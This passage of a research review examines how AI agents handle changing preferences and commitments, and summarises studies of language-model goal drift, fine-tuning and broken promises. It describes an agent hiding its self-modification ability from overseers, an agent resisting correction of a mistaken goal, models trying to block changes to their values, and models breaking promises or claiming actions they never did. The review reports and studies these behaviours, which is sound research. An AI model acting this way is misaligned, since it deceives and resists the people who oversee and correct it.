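Preferences can also change without any new data, as in the 16-or-30 example. Miller and Yampolskiy think an AGI could easily have this problem. If its utility function emerged unpredictably from its code, its preferences would almost certainly be inconsistent over time, because most ways of discounting the future are inconsistent. If it took its preferences from people, it might copy their inconsistencies.

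The first of these claims describes the range of possible discount functions but shows little about which ones are likely. Designers usually choose exponential discounting because it is easy to work with. Halevy's results suggest that stable present bias in people may be less common than economists once thought.

Markets could also remove part of the problem. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an agent that can borrow and lend at a fixed interest rate will discount money exponentially, however it discounts other rewards. If the 16 and the 30 were sums of money, an agent that could borrow at less than 87.5 per cent interest a day could borrow 16 on Tuesday, wait for the 30, and have money left after repaying the loan. This would not work for rewards the agent could not trade.

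An agent that can edit its own preferences has a more direct solution. Its original weights are 1/(1+t), where t is the number of days until a reward. Miller and Yampolskiy propose replacing them with 1/(1+t+m), where m is the number of days since the agent made the change. If it makes the change on Monday, m is 1 on Tuesday. The 16 is then worth 16/2 = 8 and the 30 is worth 30/3 = 10, the same as on Monday, so the agent waits for the 30. The table also shows what happens if the same choice comes up a week later.

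| When the agent makes the change | 16 and 30, as valued this Tuesday | 16 and 30, as valued next Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 and 15: takes the 16 | 16 and 15: takes the 16 |
| Monday | 8 and 10: waits | 1.78 and 3: waits |
| This Tuesday | 16 and 15: takes the 16 | 2 and 3.33: waits |

By waiting until Tuesday to make the change, the agent can give in now and be patient from next week, a plan that people find hard to carry out. The agent does not have to trust next week's self to be patient, because it has changed what that self will want.

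The change also keeps the flexibility that a ban would remove. If an urgent bill makes the early reward worth 25, the repaired agent values it at 12.5 on Tuesday and takes it. Without needing any resolve, it does as well as a resolute agent that reconsiders only for good reasons.

However, the repair gives permanent authority to the self that makes it, and later selves that would have used the old weights have no say. As m grows, the agent becomes more and more patient. After a year, it would give up 16 today for anything above about 16.04 tomorrow. Its first self wanted this because it gave almost equal weight to two neighbouring days a year away.

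Miller and Yampolskiy argue that the agent could not prefer to leave its future preferences unchanged, because any preferences it preferred would already be its present ones. This is convincing if its later selves differ only in how much weight they give to different dates. But if a change in the discount function comes with greater knowledge or better judgment, the agent may have reason to trust its later self about other matters, and should be careful about what else it fixes in place.

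### Why an agent might leave its preferences alone

Miller and Yampolskiy give six reasons why an agent might not make the repair, at least at first. Its designers may have prevented it from changing its utility function, perhaps because they thought the function was already right. The agent might also dislike changing itself, or find that the change would interfere with another goal. They compare the agent to a woman who wants to marry a very charitable person but dislikes coming second to strangers. She could remove the dislike, but she might feel that doing so would change too much of who she is.

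The agent might also have an easier way to control its later self, such as making it less intelligent or limiting its resources and information. If the later self knew about this, it might follow the earlier plan because it recognised that the earlier self had been better placed to decide. This would work only if the earlier self could say in advance what to do in most situations, and a less capable self might make serious mistakes in the others.

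The agent might also delay the repair to hide from its human overseers that it could change itself, or because it had something more urgent to do. If it wanted as many of the universe's resources as possible, even a few nanoseconds could matter, because some of those resources keep moving out of reach as the universe expands.

The last reason is that the repair depends on a clock. Under relativity, clocks run at different rates for observers moving at very different speeds or in gravitational fields of different strengths. A copy of the agent sent to another solar system could return with a smaller m than the original and prefer different trade-offs. A later self only partly bound by its predecessor might choose a route that changed how much time passed for it.

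Some of these reasons are much more likely to matter than others. A restriction on self-modification could affect an ordinary AI system, while relativity would matter only to a very unusual one. The repair also assumes that the agent has an explicit discount function it can edit, and a system whose goals are spread across its heuristics would not have one.

### Reinforcement learning when preferences reverse

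In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Its designers usually discount future rewards exponentially. If they choose another discount function, they have to decide whose preferences the program should act on.

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) build agents that keep the first self's preferences. An agent that restarted its weights of 1/(1+t) at every step would reverse its preferences, so they make the agent's policy depend on how many steps have passed since the start. This is in effect Miller and Yampolskiy's repair, with m counted from the beginning of the task.

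Moghimi and colleagues criticise an earlier method by Fedus and others for ignoring how much time has passed, and report that their own did better on a set of Atari video games. For tasks with no fixed end, they propose an approximation in which the program follows the chosen discount function up to a certain point and discounts exponentially after that.

For an agent of this kind, the second premise is false, or at least harmless. Its designers have written its first self's weights into the policy, so its later choices depend on those weights, and it has no later preferences about timing that could conflict with them.

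Other researchers assume that each self will act on its own preferences. They look for an intrapersonal equilibrium, which is a policy that no self would want to depart from. In the 16-or-30 example, this policy takes the 16. Cao and Wang (2026) note in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization* that many reinforcement-learning algorithms for non-exponential discounting instead find the policy that the first self prefers.

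Equilibrium policies can be hard to find. Suppose every self must follow the same rule, and each would do a chore only if it expected the next self not to. If the rule is never to do the chore, each self wants to do it, but if the rule is always to do it, each self wants to skip it. The only equilibrium is for each self to choose at random, with probabilities that give no self a reason to change.

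Cao and Wang prove that such randomised equilibria exist in a broad class of problems. Their method gives the agent a small bonus for acting unpredictably and then reduces the bonus to zero. They also study an algorithm that guesses what later selves will do, finds the best response, uses that response as its next guess and repeats. With the bonus in place, the algorithm settles on an equilibrium if the agent discounts the future heavily enough. In an example with weaker discounting, it can alternate forever between two policies, even though there is only one equilibrium.

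In *Deterministic Policy Gradient for Learning Equilibrium in Time-Inconsistent Control Problems*, Guo, Huang and Yu (2026) trained a program to find equilibrium policies without telling it the rules of its environment. They tested it on two investment problems. In the first, the investor balanced average returns against risk, which can make plans inconsistent even without unusual discounting. After 10,000 rounds of training, the program's policy was close to the known solution. In the second, the investor used non-exponential discounting, and the results varied more between training runs than with exponential discounting.

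Games and investment problems with known solutions are much simpler than the tasks people give to general-purpose AI systems. This research shows that designers can choose between a policy that keeps the first self's plan and one that every self will accept. It also suggests that an agent whose selves disagree may be harder to train, which gives designers a practical reason to prefer exponential discounting.

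### Whether a less capable self can bind a wiser one

An agent whose values may shift in unforeseen ways could try to keep them steady, since it cannot solve the problem by choosing a discount function. Forethought describes how an institution run by AI systems might do this. When facing a difficult decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, give it the relevant information and ask it what to do. It could also consult many copies with different backgrounds and follow the majority.

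The wife of Parfit's nobleman could only guess whether the young socialist would have changed his mind if he had known what the older man knew. With an artificial agent, an institution could give a stored copy of the earlier version the later one's knowledge and ask whether it would change its mind. But this information might also change the copy's values. Forethought suggests informing several copies in different ways and letting them discuss the answer.

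A majority vote helps only if copies drift independently. If each of five copies has an independent 10 per cent chance of having drifted, the chance that at least three have drifted is below 1 per cent. If they all drift because they have read the same material, the vote gives no protection.

Ngo is more interested in agents whose goals change. He suggests thinking of such an agent's goals as parties that bargain with one another, so that an early goal can keep some influence after more sophisticated goals develop. One objection is that a neural network does not decide how its training changes it. Ngo replies that a capable system might eventually influence its training, for example by choosing the data, exploring selectively or persuading the people in charge.

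He also asks what would make a bargain between goals binding if nobody outside the agent enforced it. A later version of the agent may be under great pressure to break an earlier version's commitment, especially if the earlier version was badly mistaken and keeping the commitment would now mean giving up a great deal. The earlier version would also typically be too unsophisticated to predict whether its successor would keep the commitment, so planning by forecasting its later choices would be of little help.

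Ngo's tentative answer is self-trust. An agent that breaks its past self's commitments has to ask what will stop its future self from breaking the ones it makes now. All the versions gain if each is loyal to the one before, so keeping commitments might become a natural point of agreement for many agents. He adds that a later self with more intelligence and resources can often honour a past self's wishes easily.

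Suppose that each version of an agent loses 2 units of value by honouring its predecessor's commitment, and gains 5 if its successor honours the commitment it makes. Honouring its predecessor's commitment is worthwhile if doing so makes its successor more than 40 percentage points more likely to honour its own. But if its predecessor made a mistake and honouring the commitment would lose it 6 units, no increase is large enough, because it can gain at most 5.

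An agent's loyalty today might make its successor more loyal through a record that the successor reads, just as a smoker's past abstinence gives her confidence in herself. Or the agent might reason that its successor thinks as it does and will reach the same decision. That reasoning works best when the two versions are alike, but Ngo's doubt is about a much wiser successor. He calls the whole proposal speculative and treats whether such a point of agreement exists as a question for research.

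### Protecting a mistaken preference

The more successfully an agent protects its preferences, the harder it is to correct them. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that if designers gave their realistic agent the wrong utility function and later tried to replace it, the agent would resist. It might also stop itself from exploring new options, because exploration usually lowers the reward it expects.

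Such an agent would count losing its goal as a loss, however badly its designers chose it, because it judges every outcome by that goal. So it would not give up the goal just because the goal might be wrong. For the designers, an agent that could not coordinate with its later selves might even be safer, since a mistaken goal would be less likely to last.

The assistant that wants its client to have the report she prefers seems to avoid this problem, because it treats feedback as information and has a reason to welcome correction. But people's preferences change too, and an assistant may be able to change them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions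 and order fast food. The assistant then has to decide whether to follow her earlier or later instructions, as a doctor does when a patient has signed a Ulysses contract.

Carroll and colleagues show that two simple rules for an AI system can go wrong. One is to satisfy whatever preferences the user has at each moment. In their example, Bob does not want his AI system to show him conspiracy theories, but if he saw them, he would become a believer and want more. Under this rule, the first conspiracy theory counts as −100 because he still dislikes it, but each later one counts as 100. Over more than two steps, the system gets the highest total by turning him into a conspiracy theorist.

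The other rule is to keep serving the preferences Bob had at the start. This protects him if he begins with no interest in conspiracy theories. If he begins as a believer, the system will keep showing them to him, and he may never get the chance to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot that learns what a user wants while he still approves of his unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may keep encouraging those patterns even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

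The mathematics does not determine which preferences should count, because the same numbers can also describe a case in which the system's influence on Bob seems like an improvement. Similarly, whether the nobleman's wife seemed right to hold him to his youthful views depended on what those views were. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose preferences an AI system should serve, and found that each either encouraged undesirable influence or made the system too cautious to be useful. They remain cautiously optimistic because people often manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of whose preferences to serve.

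Their analysis is about the preferences of the people an AI system serves, but an agent deciding how to treat its own later preferences faces a similar choice. If it always follows its first preferences, it keeps any mistakes in them. If it cares only about satisfying whatever preferences it has later, it has a reason to make them easy to satisfy, as the hedonistic chess player did.

An agent might avoid some of this by protecting less. Miller and Yampolskiy's repair fixes only how the agent weighs rewards at different dates, so it need not prevent the agent from learning what people want. They advise designers who can choose a utility function to pick one that is consistent over time, because this would make the agent somewhat simpler to align with human values. Preventing all drift would require much stronger measures. Forethought notes that a very conservative institution could keep its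 AI systems away from any reasoning that might change their values. In the extreme case, this would mean halting progress in philosophy. If the institution's original values were poorly chosen, its systems would then have no way to discover that.

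## What tests of language-model agents show about drift and kept promises

An artificial agent has to coordinate with its later selves only if its preferences can change. Most agents in use today run on a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that can answer messages and operate tools such as a calendar. Researchers look for changes in these agents by watching their behaviour over one long session, by comparing a model's preferences before and after further training, or by comparing a model's statements about what it would do with what it did.

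An agent can break a promise for different reasons. If it promises a report for Friday and sends nothing, it may no longer want to send the report, may have lost track of the promise, or may remember the promise and still fail to act. Only the first case is a conflict between what the agent wants now and what it wanted earlier. If the agent forgot, it needs a reminder rather than a commitment device.

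### Drift during a long session

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, and these usually stay fixed during a session. The *context*, the text the model reads before each response, changes as the session goes on. It includes the model's instructions and a record of its own actions. By Everitt and colleagues' definition, an agent that behaves differently late in a session is still following a single policy. But its behaviour may gradually move away from the goal its users gave it, which researchers call *goal drift*.

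Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, measured goal drift in a simulated investment fund. The agent's standing instructions, given in its system prompt, were either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies it invested in. Over 30 simulated quarters, it received emails and news articles that favoured the other goal but contained no instruction to switch. The drift score compares this run with one without such pressure. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into stocks that suit its goal without pressure and 60 per cent under pressure, it scores 0.2.

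GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku all drifted from their assigned goals. Their drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. They drifted much less when the system prompt also told them that the assigned goal was their only one and that they should ignore the other.

In a harder version, the agent had to pursue profits for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then return to cutting them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profits, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16. The agents were worse at selling the stocks they no longer needed than at buying the right new ones.

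Most of the drift disappeared when Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with filler text of the same length, so forgetting instructions that were far back in the text was not the main cause. When they replaced the agent's past responses with nonsense, drift rose with the number of those responses. They suspect that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, although most of the correlations behind this were not statistically significant. An agent that only repeats its earlier behaviour has not changed its preferences.

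The agents' statements are harder to interpret. When the researchers asked them at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named one that conflicted with its instructions. Its goal may have changed, or it may have inferred a goal from the record of its actions.

### Taking over another agent's drift

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the simulation with more recent models: GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They tested Claude and Gemini with and without extended reasoning before each action. When given a strongly worded instruction to maximise profits, none of the models drifted over 30 quarters, apart from small fluctuations.

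The models did less well when they took over a session in which the older GPT-4o mini had already drifted from its goal for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and usually increased it. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In a longer test that also included a switch of goals, only GPT-5.1 did.

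An agent that takes over half-finished work is much like a later self that inherits an earlier self's record. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a smoker stops trying to quit after a lapse because it lowers her confidence in her own will. The language models, however, could have drifted just by continuing the pattern in the work they took over, without drawing any conclusion about themselves.

Menon and colleagues also tested whether drift comes from a general failure to follow the system prompt. They gave each model a system prompt with instructions to maximise profits and a user message with instructions to minimise emissions. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini followed the system prompt in every run. Qwen3-235B followed it the next most often, even though it had drifted easily. Both versions of Gemini usually followed the user. So how well a model obeys its system prompt is a poor predictor of how well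 it resists drift.

Some of the apparent drift came from unclear instructions. GPT-5-mini returned fully to its goal only when the prompt specified that its budget included the stocks it already held. In other cases, models put new money into the right stocks but kept the wrong ones, even though the prompt was explicit.

An agent can fail in this way without having forgotten anything. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the model gpt-oss-20b navigate a grid with a locked door. The model was shown the whole grid at every step, so it had nothing to remember. In three cases the researchers examined, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and moved towards the wall anyway. They also estimated the model's beliefs and preferences from its internal activity and its choices. By this measure, its actions fitted its beliefs better after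 it had reasoned, although those beliefs had become less precise. These estimates are indirect, and the task was far simpler than managing a fund.

Whether persistence counts as drift depends on which goal is the standard. In another test, Menon and colleagues replaced the goal in the system prompt after 15 quarters without announcing the change. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and all the GPT and Gemini models switched. The models that kept the old goal failed because they disobeyed their current instructions, even though they were consistent with their earlier behavior.

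In a simulated emergency room, the agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones while messages urged it to treat the sickest first. Most of the newer models kept to the assigned goal, and most also returned to it after taking over from GPT-4o mini. A model that abandoned the goal may have been acting on values it had learnt in training, in which case it failed to follow instructions but its preferences didn't change. The models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not hold for later ones.

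### Whether drift keeps growing

In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) tested whether drift accumulates without limit, in which case long tasks would always end badly. They used three older models (Qwen2 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1). In one task, a model had to keep writing in a formal style while the user asked for something more conversational. In others, it played a shop or airline customer with a particular goal. The researchers measured drift by comparing the model's probabilities for possible next words with those of GPT-4.1, which they used as a standard for keeping to the goal.

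The gap between the models fluctuated around a steady level instead of growing. To estimate that level, Dongre and colleagues fitted the equation *change in gap = a + b × current gap*. If a is 10 and b is −0.5, a gap of 24 shrinks by 2 on average and a gap of 16 grows by 2, so the gap settles around 20. For the smaller Llama model, they estimated the level at 20.4. When they restated the goal at two points in the conversation, the estimate fell to 17.6.

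The evidence for a steady level is weaker than it appears from these figures. The conversations were short, and random noise alone can make b negative, because an unusually high reading tends to be followed by a lower one. The gap also includes differences between the two models that are unrelated to drift.

Because reminders helped, the results look more like partial forgetting than a change of preference. But a reminder also repeats the instruction, so it could help even a model that had forgotten nothing. Dongre and colleagues did not test newer models for drift.

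### Preferences after further training

A model's preferences can drift during a session without staying changed afterwards. *Fine-tuning*, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of texts, alters the weights, so it can change preferences permanently. In *Assert, don't describe* (2026), researchers fine-tuned two small models on sets of 100 passages about animal welfare, then measured how strongly each model favoured it. Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.805, slightly above its starting level, after training on passages without hedging, and 0.663 after training on hedged ones.

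Most of the training sets lowered Llama's expressed concern for animals, whereas the larger Mistral-7B mostly stayed at or slightly above its starting level. So 100 passages were enough to change the preferences that the models express. However, the change concerned the same subject as the training texts, and both models are much smaller than the leading ones.

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Nature* in January 2026 that fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can make it broadly misaligned, meaning that it behaves in ways its developers would not want in many situations unrelated to that task. *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026) makes a similar claim about agents that process images as well as text.

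Ordinary training may have milder effects than training on a narrow subject. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that narrow training strongly biases a model's internal activity towards its subject, even when the model reads unrelated text. Mixing in some of the more varied text from the original training removed most of the bias. Models trained only on narrow material may therefore be a poor guide to what happens when a company trains a model more broadly.

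*PRISM-X* (2026) studied a more ordinary kind of training, in which models learn from the responses people prefer. On a scale from 1 to 10, fine-tuning raised sycophancy by 0.50 and the tendency to seek a relationship with the user by 0.63. These changes in how a model responds don't show that it has acquired new goals. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) measures models repeatedly during training to trace such changes as they happen. It covers eight combinations of base model, feedback data and training method, so researchers can investigate which of these causes a shift.

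None of these comparisons shows whether the model would have opposed the change beforehand. Arike and colleagues cite 2024 work by Ryan Greenblatt and others, who found that a model sometimes tried to prevent its values from being modified, even though it wasn't prompted to. Omohundro expected advanced systems to behave this way.

An agent might also revise its preferences just by thinking about them. Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) argued in *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* that to complete long tasks, an agent must be able to drop failing strategies, and that this ability could also lead it to reconsider its highest goals. If it would reject those goals on reflection, people could rely on it only until it reflected on them. Holton's advice not to reopen a resolution would protect such an agent's goals, but might make it worse at long tasks.

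Lucassen and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on preference cycles, like Alex's over the three types of computer, to see how strongly reflection pushed the models towards stable preferences. They found that the more capable model was less stable. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and both are several generations old. The test also measured readiness to revise preferences rather than change that had already happened.

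### Promises that conflict with a payoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested whether nine models would do what they had publicly announced when they could gain by doing something else. In one of their six games, each player has 5 tokens and chooses how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.5 and divides it equally. If three players each announce 5 and keep their word, each receives 7.5. If one of them contributes nothing instead, that player ends up with 10 and the others with 5 each.

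Across all the games, the models broke 56.6 per cent of their promises. Individual rates ranged from 29.4 per cent for Qwen3-30B to 68.2 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, with GPT-5 at 63.9 per cent. On average, models broke their promises 72.9 per cent of the time when they could gain by it without making the group worse off, and 38.4 per cent of the time when their gain would make the group worse off.

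These figures suggest that the models gave an announced promise little weight against the prompt's instruction to maximise their own payoff. They are not evidence of forgetting, because the prompt restated the promise just before the model acted. Nor are they evidence of a failure to follow instructions, because the prompt did not tell the model to keep its word.

The researchers assigned the models their promises. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that breaks an assigned promise would probably also break one it chose to make. People may be different, since Vanberg's experiment suggests that they care specifically about keeping their own word. Choosing to make a promise might also be a sign that a model was already inclined to keep it.

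Shi and colleagues add that in most cases where a model broke a promise, it gave no sign in its written reasoning that it knew it was doing so. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model could have noticed without mentioning it. The newest models they tested are from 2025.

### Promises with nobody left to keep them

A chatbot that offers to remind a user tomorrow may have no way of doing so, because it runs only when someone writes to it. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, tested how often models make such promises. They gave 293 requests, such as to remember an allergy for next time, to four models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models had no tools and no information about when they would run, 45.9 per cent of their responses either promised something the model could not do or, less often, claimed that it had already done it.

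The models were wrong about what they would be able to do later, because they assumed they would still be at work then. They had not changed their minds or forgotten anything. Their error also differs from that of a naive agent, which is wrong about what its later selves will want.

If this is a factual mistake, supplying the facts should help. Telling the models that they ran only when the user wrote reduced the failure rate to 25.0 per cent, but it made no difference when the models had a scheduling tool. Some still promised a reminder without setting one, even though the later self could have kept the promise if the earlier one had used the tool. A program that checked each reply and sent faulty ones back to the model for rewriting reduced failures in both cases, but it did so by removing the promise, not by getting the model to set the reminder.

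GPT-6.1 Sol, a much newer model, failed in only 4.4 per cent of responses without tools. It usually explained that it could not do what the user wanted. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses, including its own. People also checked a sample of the smaller models' responses and found that the judging had been too strict. Allowing for this, Tang and colleagues put those models' failure rate at 31.5 per cent or more.

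### Forgotten promises and invalid releases

An agent that can keep a promise must also remember it and know who may cancel it, normally the person who received the promise. In *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?*, Wei, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested this in a simulated office chat. Alice asks the agent to book a room once an agenda is final, and the agent promises to do so. In some versions, someone cancels the request before the agenda becomes final. In others, nobody cancels, or Alice cancels but a colleague tells the agent to go ahead after all.

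The table shows how often each model made four kinds of mistake when its instructions did not cover who could cancel.

| Model | Dropped a promise nobody had cancelled | Acted after the requester cancelled | Dropped it at the word of a colleague or bot, without checking | Acted when a colleague revived a cancelled promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% | 94% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 8% | 39% | 19% | 100% |
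| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 39% | 61% | 67% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% | 72% |
| gpt-6-luna | 36% | 8% | 58% | 72% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 17% | 0% | 28% | 8% |

Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when a colleague had, so it was mostly losing track of them. Some of the other dropped promises came from requests that left out necessary text, and several models asked about the missing text instead of acting. Qwen3.5-9B typically acknowledged Alice's cancellation and then booked the room a few turns later. Obeying someone who has no right to cancel is a different kind of error, and the table's figures for that error also cover hints and messages from bots. The rates were higher when a colleague cancelled directly, with Qwen3.8-27B dropping the promise 89 per cent of the time and gpt-6.1-sol 83 per cent.

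Wei and colleagues separated these errors by giving the models different pieces of information. Telling them that only the person who received a promise, or someone that person names, can cancel it reduced how often Qwen3.8-27B wrongly dropped promises from 64 to 37 per cent, and how often gpt-6.1-sol did so from 28 to 7 per cent. It did little to stop the smaller models from acting on promises that Alice had cancelled, but a record of whether each promise was still in force did help with this. The models therefore acted on validly cancelled promises mainly because they failed to keep track of them, and obeyed bystanders largely because they didn't apply the rule about who can cancel.

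When the models kept such a record themselves, four of the five stopped acting on cancelled promises. With both the record and a written policy on cancellation, gpt-6-luna handled 83 per cent of cases correctly, compared with 49 per cent with the policy alone. None of this required changing the models' preferences. The tests included models from 2026, and even the best of them needed the rule stated explicitly.

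### Choices between sooner and later rewards

Preference reversals could make a model abandon its plans even if it remembered every promise. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) reports small language models' answers to a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how steeply people discount delayed money. The answers are used to estimate k in the hyperbolic formula 1/(1+kt), where t is the delay. People have a k of about 0.013, while the models' k was below 0.005. If t is in days, a reward loses half its value after about 77 days for a typical person and after more than 200 for the models. The agent in the 16-or-30 example has a k of 1.

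Answers from a single session are evidence of preference reversals only under Halevy's assumption of time invariance. A model with fixed weights nearly meets this assumption if it gets the same prompt each time, but an agent that carries a growing record of its work into each choice may not.

A model's patience also depends on how it is asked. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more biased towards the present, but made an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues (2025) found in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* that DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt encouraged them to think about the future. If a new prompt can change the choice, the choice may reflect the prompt more than a lasting preference. A model that adopts the outlook its prompt suggests may just be following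 instructions.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models could take a deadline into account when choosing between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. With a deadline of one to five years, only the smaller sum would arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still picked the larger sum about half the time, and its choice depended mainly on the order of the options. Without a deadline, its preference stayed the same when the order changed. The model failed because it reasoned poorly about the deadline, not because it changed how much it valued the future.

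Of the 30 models compared, only leading commercial ones, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, chose at least 95 per cent of the time the option that could meet the deadline. The smaller Claude models did so by following a simple rule that failed when the deadline was further away.
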